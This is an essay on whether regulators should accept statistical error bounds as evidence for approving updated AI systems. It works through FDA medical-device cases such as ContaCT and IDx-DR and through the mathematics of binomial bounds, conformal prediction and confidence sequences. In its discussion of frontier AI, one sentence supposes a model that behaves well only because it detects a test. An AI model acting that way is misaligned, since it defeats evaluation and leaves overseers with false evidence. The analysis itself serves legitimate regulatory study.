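# Whether regulators should accept statistical guarantees as evidence for updating AI systems

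## The question and the argument for accepting guarantees

Regulators usually assess a product once, before its maker sells it. That works well enough for a drug or a scalpel, which can stay the same for years, but less well for artificial intelligence, whose makers can release a new version at any time. An update is any change to a released AI system that can alter its outputs, such as retraining on new data, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or replacing the underlying model. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on how to validate AI agents, attributes the difficulty to timing, because regulators typically define the evidence they require at release, while the systems keep changing afterwards through new models, tools and data.

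One proposed remedy is for regulators to approve a testing procedure once and then accept its result as the evidence for every later version. The result is a limit on the error rate, stated with a level of confidence. Much of the detailed work on this idea concerns medical software, but the same question arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Software that flags strokes

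In February 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted the company Viz.ai to market ContaCT, a program that searches CT scans of the brain for large vessel occlusions, which are blockages in the brain's main arteries that cause strokes. When the program detects a suspected blockage, it texts a stroke specialist, who might otherwise hear of the patient only after a radiologist had read the scan and reported it. Radiologists still read every scan, so if the program misses a blockage, the patient gets the usual care at the usual speed, and a false alarm takes up a little of the specialist's time.

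Viz.ai's main evidence was a test on 300 past scans, half of which showed a blockage. The test had two main endpoints, or measured quantities. FDA's decision summary, reprinted in Innolitics' *DEN170073*, reports a sensitivity (the share of blockages that the program flagged) of 87.8% and a specificity (the share of clear scans that it did not flag) of 89.6%. In 44 cases that the program flagged correctly, it sent its message about 7 minutes after the scan on average, compared with 59 minutes under usual care.

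A device regulator authorizes a particular device for a stated use, based on evidence the maker submits. In the United States, most AI devices enter the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new notification, as FDA (2026) reminded the maker of Rapid VO, a newer stroke alert. The maker doesn't need to submit one if the change fits a plan for future changes that the agency cleared along with the device.

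Suppose the maker of a stroke alert wants to release a retrained version every month. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) consider roughly this arrangement in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, with ContaCT as one of their examples. The company might train on more scans, extract different features from the images, or add information from patients' records. Such frequent change is plausible. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* tested another Viz.ai product, which detects bleeding in the brain, and notes that the company had updated the algorithm multiple times since the analysis, so the published figures describe an older version.

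Giving each version a new review is slow. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers all 168 AI devices that FDA authorized in 2024 and reports a median of 151 days from submission to clearance for a 510(k). According to MedTech Dive (2026), the average across all devices was about 156 days in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a company that releases a version every month would have five newer versions waiting by the time FDA decided on the first.

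The Special 510(k), a quicker route for some changes, weakens the complaint about delay. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* reports a median of 29 days for Specials, against 170.5 for ordinary notifications. Monthly updates to a single product could therefore just about be reviewed in time, but the number of products is a problem. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. If makers submitted a new version of each device every month, those devices alone would generate 3,060 notifications a year. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* lists 3,131 for medical devices of all kinds in fiscal year 2024, when FDA missed its target for average decision time.

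The maker could instead leave the model locked, meaning it stays fixed after authorization until the maker deliberately releases a new version. Patients then miss any improvement that retraining on new data could have brought. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, a developer retrained a simple model forty times as data accumulated. The locked first version stayed at a sensitivity of 57%, while releasing every retrained version brought sensitivity to 96% by the end. The gap was so wide in large part because the first version was trained on data from only 20 simulated patients. A commercial stroke alert is initially trained on thousands of scans, so retraining would presumably improve it less.

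The remaining option is to let the maker release whatever it likes. In the same simulations, when each proposed version was slightly worse on balance than the one in use, releasing all of them always ended in a classifier whose output carried no information. A company acting in good faith may still propose worse versions if it simplifies its model to save money, fits it too closely to the quirks of its training data, or trains it on patients who do not resemble later ones. A company could also act in bad faith. Feng and colleagues point to drug makers who altered products to extend patents or to keep changing what competitors had to match.

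### The argument in premises

A statistical guarantee, or bound, is meant to solve this problem. It is a statement that an error rate is below a given value, and it comes from a procedure that is wrong no more often than a stated rate if its assumptions hold. For example, ContaCT's test showed with 95% confidence that sensitivity was between 81.2% and 92.5%, and therefore that the program missed fewer than 19 in 100 blockages. The maker could repeat the calculation for every retrained version and release only those whose error bound is below a set threshold. The regulator would need to approve the procedure and the threshold only once.

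The case for accepting such bounds as the evidence for updates then runs as follows:

1. A valid bound limits how badly a system performs.
2. A regulator can set the threshold and trust the procedure.
3. A procedure that the regulator has approved once can stand in for review of each version.
4. Error stays controlled over many updates.
5. The test data represent actual use.
6. Post-market surveillance, the collection and review of evidence about a product after its release, catches what the bound misses.

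If all six conditions hold, a regulator loses little by accepting the bound and saves a lot of time. Each condition is plausible but requires more than it appears to.

A bound limits the error rate averaged over a group of cases, so performance can still be poor or unknown for part of that group. Rapid VO, the stroke alert that FDA cleared in July 2026, had an overall sensitivity of 95.6%, and the lower end of its 95% interval was 90.1%. For blockages of the basilar artery, at the base of the brain, the test set had 19 scans. Sensitivity for those was 84.2%, and the lower end of the interval was 62.4%.

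Setting the threshold is a judgement about harm, and statistics can inform it but not settle it. The cleared plan for Rapid VO requires, among other things, that the lower end of the interval for both sensitivity and specificity be at least 80% for retrained versions, and someone had to decide that 80% was enough. Feng and colleagues observe that the choice gets harder with several endpoints, because someone must also decide whether all of them have to improve and, if one may fall while another rises, by how much. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a discussion paper of August 2026 in which FDA seeks advice on endpoints and sample sizes for devices built on generative AI. Lenz complains that the discussion paper omits an earlier question, which is how makers should arrive at the design requirements from which any pass mark has to follow. Trust in the procedure is a separate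 matter, since the company that hopes to sell the update usually runs the test.

The proposal saves labour by assuming that a statistical guarantee can stand in for review. That assumption is most plausible when later versions differ from the first in ways the regulator foresaw. It is easier to accept for a stroke model retrained on more scans of the same type than for one that begins to use patients' records, because what hospitals record and leave blank changes over time, and the approved test may never have covered such changes. American practice already reflects this distinction, since an authorized change plan applies only to the modifications it specifies (*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, 2026).

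The risk of error grows with repeated updates. At 95% confidence, a procedure may give a false bound in up to one use in twenty. That seems tolerable for a single authorization, but over twelve monthly versions the chance of at least one false bound can reach 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, if the errors are independent. Small losses can also accumulate when each new version only has to be nearly as good as the last, which statisticians call bio-creep.

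Whether the test data represent actual use depends partly on the mix of patients. Half of the scans in ContaCT's test showed a blockage. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* reports on twelve months of use of the company's stroke software in a large hospital network, where 220 of 3,851 patients, or 5.7%, had a blockage in the arteries of main interest. If sensitivity and specificity were the same in both settings, about nine in ten alerts would be correct in the test set, but only about one in three in the network. The bound on sensitivity would still be true, even though most of the alerts specialists received in the network would be false.

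Sensitivity itself may also be lower in real use than on benchmarks. A meta-analysis of 45 studies of software that detects brain bleeds, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, found it was 7.0 to 8.1% lower.

Surveillance is meant to pick up such failures. For stroke software in the United States, it relies in part on reports of harm. In a letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, FDA invites voluntary reports and reminds makers and hospitals that some reports are mandatory. But a missed blockage produces no alert, so nobody has anything to report until someone compares the software's output with what the radiologist found. Even that comparison may come late. FDA has argued, in a decision that Carey reports, that the true state of a patient's disease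 may not be known until a wrong output has already led to a wrong diagnosis.

Stroke software is in some ways a friendly case for the whole argument. Each scan is a separate trial, experts can supply the right answer, and blockages are common enough for a company to collect a hundred of them. Frontier AI needs a further premise:

7. The harms that matter can be sampled.

To sample a harm, testers need cases in which it would appear about as often as it would in use, and they need to recognize it when it appears. Wrong answers to medical questions may well meet these conditions. It is much less clear that the conditions hold for a model that gives decisive help with a weapon once in many millions of conversations, or for one that behaves well because it has detected a test. Evidence about such systems is usually presented in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence,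 that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A bound can be part of a safety case, but what it can support there depends on whether testers can sample the harm.

### How much weight a bound should carry

People who take statistical evidence seriously can still disagree about what a regulator should do with it.

Under the most permissive position, a statistical bound is sufficient evidence, and a company may release, without agency review, any new version that passes the approved test. The FDA outlined a scheme with this structure in a 2019 discussion paper. The agency would approve a list of anticipated changes and a protocol for making them, and the company would then deploy those changes without further intervention. The paper did not specify what the protocol should contain, and Feng and colleagues tried to fill that gap with tests that control the rate of bad approvals. *BRIDGE* (2026)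 is a more recent proposal of this kind, a statistical gate intended to block updates that only appear to be improvements.

A middle position treats the bound as one part of the evidence. Feng and colleagues take this position because their policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) argues that when developers select updates using a language model as the judge of quality, independent clinical evidence should decide whether those updates reach patients. Also within this position, FDA's 2026 discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has suggested such a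 trade before and has been reluctant to make it.

On the strictest view, a statistical bound cannot replace review. The closest thing to a public test of this view was a petition that the radiology software company Harrison.ai filed with FDA in October 2025. It asked FDA to exempt manufacturers that already held a clearance for certain kinds of radiology software, including stroke alerts, from further 510(k) notifications if they accepted safeguards such as monitoring after release. *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company's defence of the petition, cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and puts AI's share of diagnostic radiology tasks in the country at around 1%. RSNA, the radiologists' society, objected that the exemption would reach far beyond incremental modifications and let entirely new products into clinics without review.

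FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. The petition relied mainly on companies' track records and on monitoring, not on a statistical bound, so the refusal does not settle the argument above. One of FDA's reasons is still relevant to it. Carey reports that FDA reviewed several years of clearances for one type of computer-aided detection software. Reviewers had put every submission on hold for reasons that included flaws in the performance testing or its results, even though many of the companies had won authorization for similar software before. If experienced makers so often get the test wrong, a bound that no reviewer has examined may not be valid. Harrison.ai's supporters could reply that fixing and approving the procedure in advance would prevent many of these flaws. FDA seems to accept something similar for changes that a maker can describe beforehand, since it recommended change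 control plans in the same letter that refused the exemption.

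## What a statistical guarantee says and what it assumes

The case for accepting statistical bounds assumes that a valid bound limits how badly a system performs. To test that assumption, suppose a program assigns each head scan one of several diagnoses. Its maker runs a new version on 1,000 scans with known diagnoses, and the program gets 30 wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but another 1,000 scans would have given a somewhat different rate, so the maker needs a limit that allows for chance differences between samples.

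### Several bounds from one test

If the true error rate is p, and the scans are independent draws from the cases of interest, then the number of errors X in n scans follows the binomial distribution:

P(X ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The exact upper bound, often called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest true error rate p at which a program would have at least a 5% chance of making as few errors as it did, or fewer. For 30 errors in 1,000, the bound is about 4.1%, so a program with a higher true error rate would make 30 or fewer errors less than 5% of the time.

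The 95% is how often the procedure gives a true bound. It is not the probability that this particular program's error rate is below 4.1%, which would also depend on what one believed about the program before testing it. The formula also assumes that the scans are independent. A thousand scans from 200 patients contain less information than a thousand scans from a thousand patients, and the formula does not correct for this.

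Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, gives a bound for any score between 0 and 1, including graded ones such as the share of a tumour that a program misses:

observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance of a false bound. With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the margin is 3.9 percentage points and the bound is 6.9%.

Both bounds are valid, but the Hoeffding bound is much looser, mostly because its margin doesn't account for how much results vary from case to case. The margin has to be wide enough for the greatest possible variation, which occurs at an error rate of 50%, where the standard deviation of a single result is 0.5. At an error rate of 3%, the standard deviation is only 0.17. The rest of the gap comes from a cruder approximation to the probability of an extreme result. At the same observed rate, the maker would need more than 12,000 scans to bring the Hoeffding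 bound down to 4.1%.

A tighter version of the inequality, which uses the observed rate, gives 4.5%. But when each outcome is either right or wrong, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends always using the exact binomial bound, because it is the most precise. If a regulator set the pass mark at 5%, the same 30 errors would pass under the exact bound but fail under the looser Hoeffding bound.

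When a test produces no errors, the exact bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand scans without an error give an upper bound of 0.3%. Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups by age or sex.

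The rule also shows how much data ambitious claims require. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the maker needs 30,000 scans without an error. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and that makers certify their systems against it, and do so again after every material update. For an automatic braking system, they borrow aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and they note that makers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size beforehand. If the figure is treated as a rate per case, that calculation gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ cases at their confidence level of 99%. The exact calculation for a test with zero failures requires far fewer cases, but still 4.6 billion.

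### Methods that choose a threshold

So far the program was fixed and the test only measured it. Another family of methods uses labelled cases to adjust the output until the error rate meets a target. The best known is conformal prediction, in which the program outputs a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, and the set contains the right diagnosis with a chosen frequency. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual version. With 1,000 scans and a target error rate α of 3%, it works as follows:

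1. Set aside the 1,000 labelled scans, which the model must not have seen in training. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each scan a score that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores from low to high. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is the 971st.
4. For a new scan, output every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

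The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that one could shuffle the calibration scans and the new scan without changing their joint distribution. Under this assumption, the new scan's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the probability that it falls among the lowest 971 is 971/1,001, or just over 97%. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model reaches 97% by listing so many diagnoses that its output is of little use.

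A set of diagnoses either contains the right one or doesn't. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, extends the idea to errors that come in degrees. One of their examples is a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, where the loss is the share of the polyp's pixels that the outline leaves out. Let λ be a setting that makes the outline more generous as it grows. The method picks the smallest λ for which

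n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration set) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. The second term treats the next, unseen case as if it will go as badly as it can. With 1,000 images and a target of 10%, the average loss on the calibration set can be at most 9.91%.

The guarantee holds only if the loss never rises as λ grows, and many useful measures don't meet that condition. Suppose the diagnostic program refers uncertain scans to a radiologist. The share of errors among the diagnoses it still issues can rise as it refers more scans, because it may refer some it would have diagnosed correctly. Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) solves part of the problem. It shows that the original proof depends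 on stability, which roughly means that no single case has much influence on the chosen setting, and extends the guarantee to other stable procedures.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the restriction. The maker lists candidate thresholds in advance and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds α. From the calibration set, the maker computes a p-value for each threshold, the probability of results at least this good if the hypothesis were true. The maker keeps the thresholds whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold kept has a true error rate of at most α, so the maker can choose any of them, even by looking at the same data again.

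Suppose the target error rate is 5%, δ is also 5%, and an error is a wrong diagnosis that the program issues instead of referring the scan. A single threshold, fixed in advance, passes with up to 38 errors in 1,000 scans. If the maker tries ten thresholds and uses the simplest correction, which divides δ by the number of tests, each passes with at most 32 errors. The maker can skip the correction by testing the thresholds one by one in an order fixed beforehand and stopping at the first failure.

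### Averages over calibration sets

Learn then Test and the two conformal methods differ in what their percentages refer to. The conformal guarantees are averages over both the new case and the calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains for conformal risk control. But a maker has only one calibration set and may have been lucky or unlucky with it.

In the running example, the 971st score leaves 29 of the 1,000 calibration scans above the threshold. If there are no ties, the true error rate that results follows a known distribution. It averages just under 3%, as promised, but it exceeds 3% for nearly half of all calibration sets and 3.9% for about one in twenty. Angelopoulos and Bates give a similar picture for a target of 10%, where 1,000 calibration cases typically lead to a true error rate between 8% and 12%. The polyp experiment shows it with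 real images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so a good many splits must have ended above the 10% target. (Some of that spread comes from the 781 images that served to check the result.)

A maker who wants 95% confidence that its particular calibration set yields an error rate of at most 3% needs a stricter threshold that allows at most 20 errors in 1,000 calibration cases instead of 29. The stricter threshold leads to longer lists of diagnoses or more referrals.

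For a decision about a particular release, the high-probability guarantee seems a better fit than the average guarantee. The average guarantee controls the error rate across many releases, each with its own fresh calibration set, and an agency that oversees thousands of releases could reasonably care about that rate. But the agency usually has to decide about one version, which the company will then sell to every customer. If that version's calibration set was an unlucky draw, lucky draws for other versions don't help its patients.

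### Looking more than once

The ordinary bounds above assume that someone fixes the number of cases beforehand and does the calculation once. Companies often watch results come in and stop when they like what they see, and each extra look is another chance for a false alarm. Ten equally spaced looks at a test with a 5% false alarm rate raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. If a company keeps looking forever, an ordinary 95% interval will eventually exclude the true value. This is a realistic worry for software updates. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) points out that release systems poll a test continuously and act as soon as it returns a verdict.

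The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays correct however often anyone checks. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give the modern theory. For an ordinary 95% interval, the following holds at each sample size t taken separately:

P(the interval at t contains the true rate) ≥ 95%

For a confidence sequence, the requirement is

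P(for every t, the interval at t contains the true rate) ≥ 95%

The only difference, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) stresses, is that "for every t" has moved inside the probability. The bound therefore remains valid even if the maker stops at any moment and for any reason, including that the latest figure looks good. Statisticians call such bounds anytime-valid.

They are wider, of course. For outcomes that are right or wrong, the simplest formula from Howard and colleagues gives an upper bound of

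observed rate + 0.85 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ)) / t)

After 1,000 scans with 30 errors, that upper bound is about 9.2%, compared with 6.9% for a single look with Hoeffding's inequality. For practical use they recommend sharper bounds that need a computer, and they report that one such bound stayed less than twice as wide as a standard fixed-sample interval over a very large range of sample sizes. Doubling the width is roughly like throwing away three quarters of the data, which may be acceptable if a company intends to monitor its product continuously anyway. The protection covers only repeated looks at one model, so a company that tries a dozen models and keeps the one with the best results still needs to correct for the number it tried.

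### Calibrated probabilities and formal proofs

Two other things are easy to confuse with statistical guarantees. One is calibration, which means that a model's stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 10% of the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 10% chance of a blocked artery turn out to have one. In the hospital network described earlier, 5.7% of patients had a blockage, so a program that gave every patient a 5.7% chance would have been perfectly calibrated there but useless. A wildly overconfident model can still have a valid bound of 4.1% on its error rate, because the bound comes from counting mistakes and doesn't depend on the model's stated probabilities.

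The term "calibration set" can be confusing, because conformal prediction needs one but does not calibrate the model's probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates treat those probabilities as a heuristic that may be arbitrarily wrong, and conformal prediction uses them only to rank possible answers.

The other is a formal proof about a model. Levy and Perl describe a well-known case in which researchers used an automated solver to prove safety properties of a small neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions. Such a proof covers every input in a stated region, and it has no confidence level because it doesn't depend on a sample. But the computation grows so fast with the size of the network that it is infeasible beyond a few thousand neurons, and the solver requires full access to the model's internals. The property must also be one that can be stated mathematically. One might prove that slightly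 altering a few pixels never changes the diagnosis, but not that the diagnosis is right, because there is no mathematical definition of a blocked artery to check it against.

The certificate that Levy and Perl propose replaces proof with sampling. Their tool disturbs an input at random many times, checks whether the model's confidence in its strongest wrong answer follows a normal distribution, and calculates from that distribution how often a disturbance would produce an error. On networks small enough for an exact count, the results came within 1% of the truth. When the inputs were sentences with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for normality. In one such experiment the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer, but Levy and Perl accept that without normality the formal guarantee is gone. So a method can be accurate without giving a guarantee.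 (An inaccuracy of that size is harmless when the threshold is 5%. It would swamp a threshold of 10⁻⁹.)

The tool also starts only from inputs that the model already classifies correctly, so the certificate puts an upper bound only on how often a disturbance makes a correct answer wrong. It doesn't count cases where the braking system misses a pedestrian in perfect conditions.

Developers can also trade one type of guarantee for another. Randomized smoothing, which combines a model's answers to many noisy copies of an image, can certify for each image separately that small changes won't alter the answer. This takes 1,950 runs of the model per image in one standard setup. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace it with a check that needs only one run and is tuned by conformal risk control. In exchange, the guarantee covers the average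 over images instead of each image. They acknowledge that the true rate of false approvals can exceed the target for a given calibration set, and that the guarantee does not apply to any particular input, class or subpopulation.

### What an average hides

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test scans come from an older type of scanner, and the program gets 10 of those wrong and 20 of the other 950. The overall error rate is still 3% and the bound of 4.1% is still correct, but patients on the older scanner face an error rate of 20%, compared with 2.1% for everyone else. An even larger gap would be consistent with the bound. If the true overall rate were 4.1% and all the errors fell on a group that makes up 5% of cases, that group's error rate would be about 80%.

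Updates make this a bigger problem because they can change which cases a system gets wrong without changing the total number of errors. If a retrained version also makes 30 errors in 1,000, but on 30 different scans, it gets the same bound as its predecessor. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models. Adapting a model to medicine could change a tenth of its answers to legal questions, and the update would still pass tests of average accuracy because the changes neither helped nor hurt overall. The same happened with ten publicly available fine-tuned models.

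*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual patient without further assumptions. Its example is a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. An average guarantee of 95% allows the doctor to be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as the predictions for older patients are right often enough to keep the average at 95%. To guarantee 95% for every individual, the method would have to reach that rate at each exact combination of age, symptoms and history. If such measurements are continuous, no earlier patient matches the new one exactly, and the outcome might jump at precisely that point, however much data there are. A method that has to work for every possible distribution must allow for the jump. Its prediction intervals then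 have infinite average length at almost every such point, which makes them useless to the doctor.

The result concerns prediction intervals, but it carries over to error rates. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for averages at a single point, and a patient's own chance of a misdiagnosis is such an average. The conclusion is less strict if we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. Data from similar patients then help estimate a patient's own risk, and the individual guarantee becomes approximately right as the sample grows. But the regulator has to accept that assumption, which the test can't fully confirm.

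A weaker requirement is that the guarantee hold for every group above a certain size, including groups that nobody has thought to name. A crude way to meet it is to lower the overall error rate. If every group with at least 10% of the patients must have an error rate of at most 5%, an overall rate of 0.5% is enough, because a group of that size with a higher error rate would push the overall rate above 0.5%. The doctor would then need 99.5% intervals instead of 95% intervals, and the 99.5% intervals can be very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better. For the scans, holding every group with at least 5% of the scans to an error rate of at most 5% would require an overall rate of 0.25%. By the rule of three, the maker could show that with 1,200 scans and no errors. A program with 30 errors in 1,000 scans has an observed error rate of 3%, which is 12 times the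 required rate.

Groups that the regulator can name, such as patients over 80 or scans from a certain machine, are much easier to handle. The maker repeats the calculation within each group, which mainly requires more cases. For the older scanner, 10 errors in 50 scans give an upper bound of about 32%. To bound that group's error rate with as many scans as the whole test used, the maker needs 1,000 scans from the older scanner, which means collecting 20,000 in total if scans arrive at random. The statistical correction for checking several groups is small by comparison. With ten groups, each bound needs a confidence level of 99.5% for all ten to hold together with 95% confidence, which raises the bound for 30 errors in 1,000 scans from 4.1% to 4.7%.

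### What an update breaks

The premise therefore holds in a narrow form. A valid bound limits the average rate of one type of error for one model version, endpoint, population and sampling method. An update does not necessarily change all four.

An update always replaces the model version, so the old bound no longer applies, even if the change looks trivial. This is the easiest problem to fix, because the maker can run the test again or directly bound the difference between the two versions. Under Levy and Perl's scheme, re-certification requires only fresh samples of the updated system's behaviour, measured against the same threshold, with no access to its internals, which they count as an advantage.

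The endpoint remains valid if the new version does the same job, but some updates change the job. For example, if an update lets the program refer difficult scans to a radiologist, the program will make fewer wrong diagnoses simply because it answers less often, and the old error rate will no longer measure what it used to.

Changing the software does not in itself change who gets scanned, but companies often release a new version to reach new users, such as children's hospitals or clinics with different machines. The population can also drift without an update, which undermines the bound on a locked model just as much. Methods for shifting data can correct some of these problems, but they require their own assumptions.

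The sampling assumption is the easiest to overlook. Companies retrain on whatever good labelled data they have, which can include the 1,000 test scans. Once those scans enter the training set, they are no longer exchangeable with the scans of future patients. A version that had memorized them would make no errors on the test, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on its error rate, even if it still misdiagnosed 3% of new patients. Engineers can cause a milder form of this problem without training on the scans, by repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes the same test. The calculation would not reveal either problem, so a regulator relying on the bound also has to know who holds the test scans and what else they have been used for.

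## What makes a performance figure count as regulatory evidence

A regulator with a valid bound on an AI system's error rate still has to decide whether that rate is low enough and whether to believe the company's test. American medical device law has dealt with both questions for decades, mostly without setting specific numbers.

### The American standard for devices

Before a new type of device goes on sale, the FDA has to find a "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. Under section 860.7 of the agency's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. The rule doesn't set a percentage for "significant portion". It dates from 1978 and was still in force in July 2026,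 according to eCFR's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2026).

A company may submit any evidence, but FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". This includes well-controlled investigations, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories and reports of significant experience with a device already on sale. It excludes isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions. Whatever its form, the evidence must allow qualified experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the device is safe and effective. The statute also uses the phrase "fairly and responsibly" (U.S. Code (2010)). Under the law, people must draw this conclusion, though a statistical bound can inform it.

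The rule says that evidence of effectiveness should normally come from well-controlled investigations, with a stated objective, a method for selecting subjects, steps to reduce bias and an account of the statistical analysis. It also requires the test device to be standardized in its design and performance. For software, this presumably means that the version must not change during the test. A company could still test a new version every month, but it probably could not pool results from before and after retraining.

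Most AI devices meet the standard of reasonable assurance only indirectly, by being equivalent to an older device. FDA applies the standard directly when it creates a new device category. For stroke alerts, the agency determined that special controls, including performance testing, would provide reasonable assurance (Federal Register, 2020). Later products in the category must meet the same controls.

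### A trial with a pass mark

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that FDA authorized to give a diagnostic result without a clinician also interpreting the image. FDA's summary, reprinted in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients at ten primary care sites. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. A specialist reading centre found more than mild disease in 198 of the 819 patients with usable results. The software flagged 173 of those 198 and cleared 556 of the other 621.

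| | Rate to rule out | Performance goal | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.4% | 81.9–92.9% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 86.9–93.1% |

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) set the rates to rule out and, before the trial, defined success as ruling out both rates, with a 2.5% chance of error for each. Observed sensitivity was above the 85% goal, but the lower end of its confidence interval was not. The trial therefore gave strong evidence that sensitivity exceeded 75% and much weaker evidence that it exceeded 85%.

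The software missed 25 of the 198 patients. By the exact binomial calculation, it could have missed up to 37 and still ruled out a sensitivity of 75%, but it could have missed at most 19 to show 85% with the same confidence. If a regulator's automatic rule for updates required "sensitivity of at least 85%", this trial would pass if the rule meant the observed rate and fail if it meant the confidence limit.

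Missing results also matter. Abràmoff and colleagues ran a worst-case analysis that assumed the software was wrong about every patient for whom the reading centre had no completed grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, below the goal, but its lower limit of 76.7% was still above the rate to rule out.

FDA authorized the software on these figures partly because it reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screening would give a missed patient another chance, and that doctors tell diabetic patients to see an eye specialist every year anyway. ContaCT, the stroke alert, had almost the same sensitivity (87.8%), but a stroke patient can't wait a year for another scan. FDA accepted that figure because radiologists would still read every scan, and it would have been much harder to defend if ContaCT had replaced them.

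### Who decides what is good enough

In the retina trial, the software missed 25 patients with disease and referred 65 who didn't need a referral. A more cautious setting would have missed fewer patients but made more unnecessary referrals. Deciding how many unnecessary appointments are worth one earlier diagnosis requires a value judgement, and measurement can then show whether a given version achieves the chosen balance.

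In practice the two get mixed up. FDA's summary attributes the retina goals partly to regulatory requirements and partly to how many patients the company expected to enrol. Other goals come from human performance. Innolitics lists a mammography program that had to exceed 80% sensitivity, a figure taken from a breast-screening benchmark, and reached 86.9%. Human performance is a sensible starting point, but it can be a low standard. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same reference standard.

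Outsiders also can't always see the performance goals a product had to meet. In the public version of FDA's summary for the stroke alert (Innolitics' *ContaCT*), the goals are blacked out, so readers learn that the product exceeded them but not what they were.

### Levy and Perl's two stages

Levy and Perl would formally separate the two decisions. In Stage One, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the input domain, the range of disturbances (such as sensor noise or changes of phrasing) under which the system must behave consistently. They compare the acceptable failure probability to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility. In Stage Two, the developer computes an upper bound on the system's failure rate and gets a certificate only if that bound is no higher than the authority's figure. Outside assessors can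 repeat the test.

The calculation uses two existing tools, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) and gRoMA. RoMA, the sampling tool described earlier, disturbs one input many times and fits a normal curve to the model's confidence in its strongest wrong answer. If these scores aren't normally distributed, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation, which reshapes skewed data, and tests them again. gRoMA runs RoMA on many correctly classified images from one category, such as pedestrians, then averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

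Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, give an example with 10,000 disturbed copies of one image. The confidence scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. An error counted only if the model's confidence in it exceeded 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so roughly 4% of disturbances would cause a failure.

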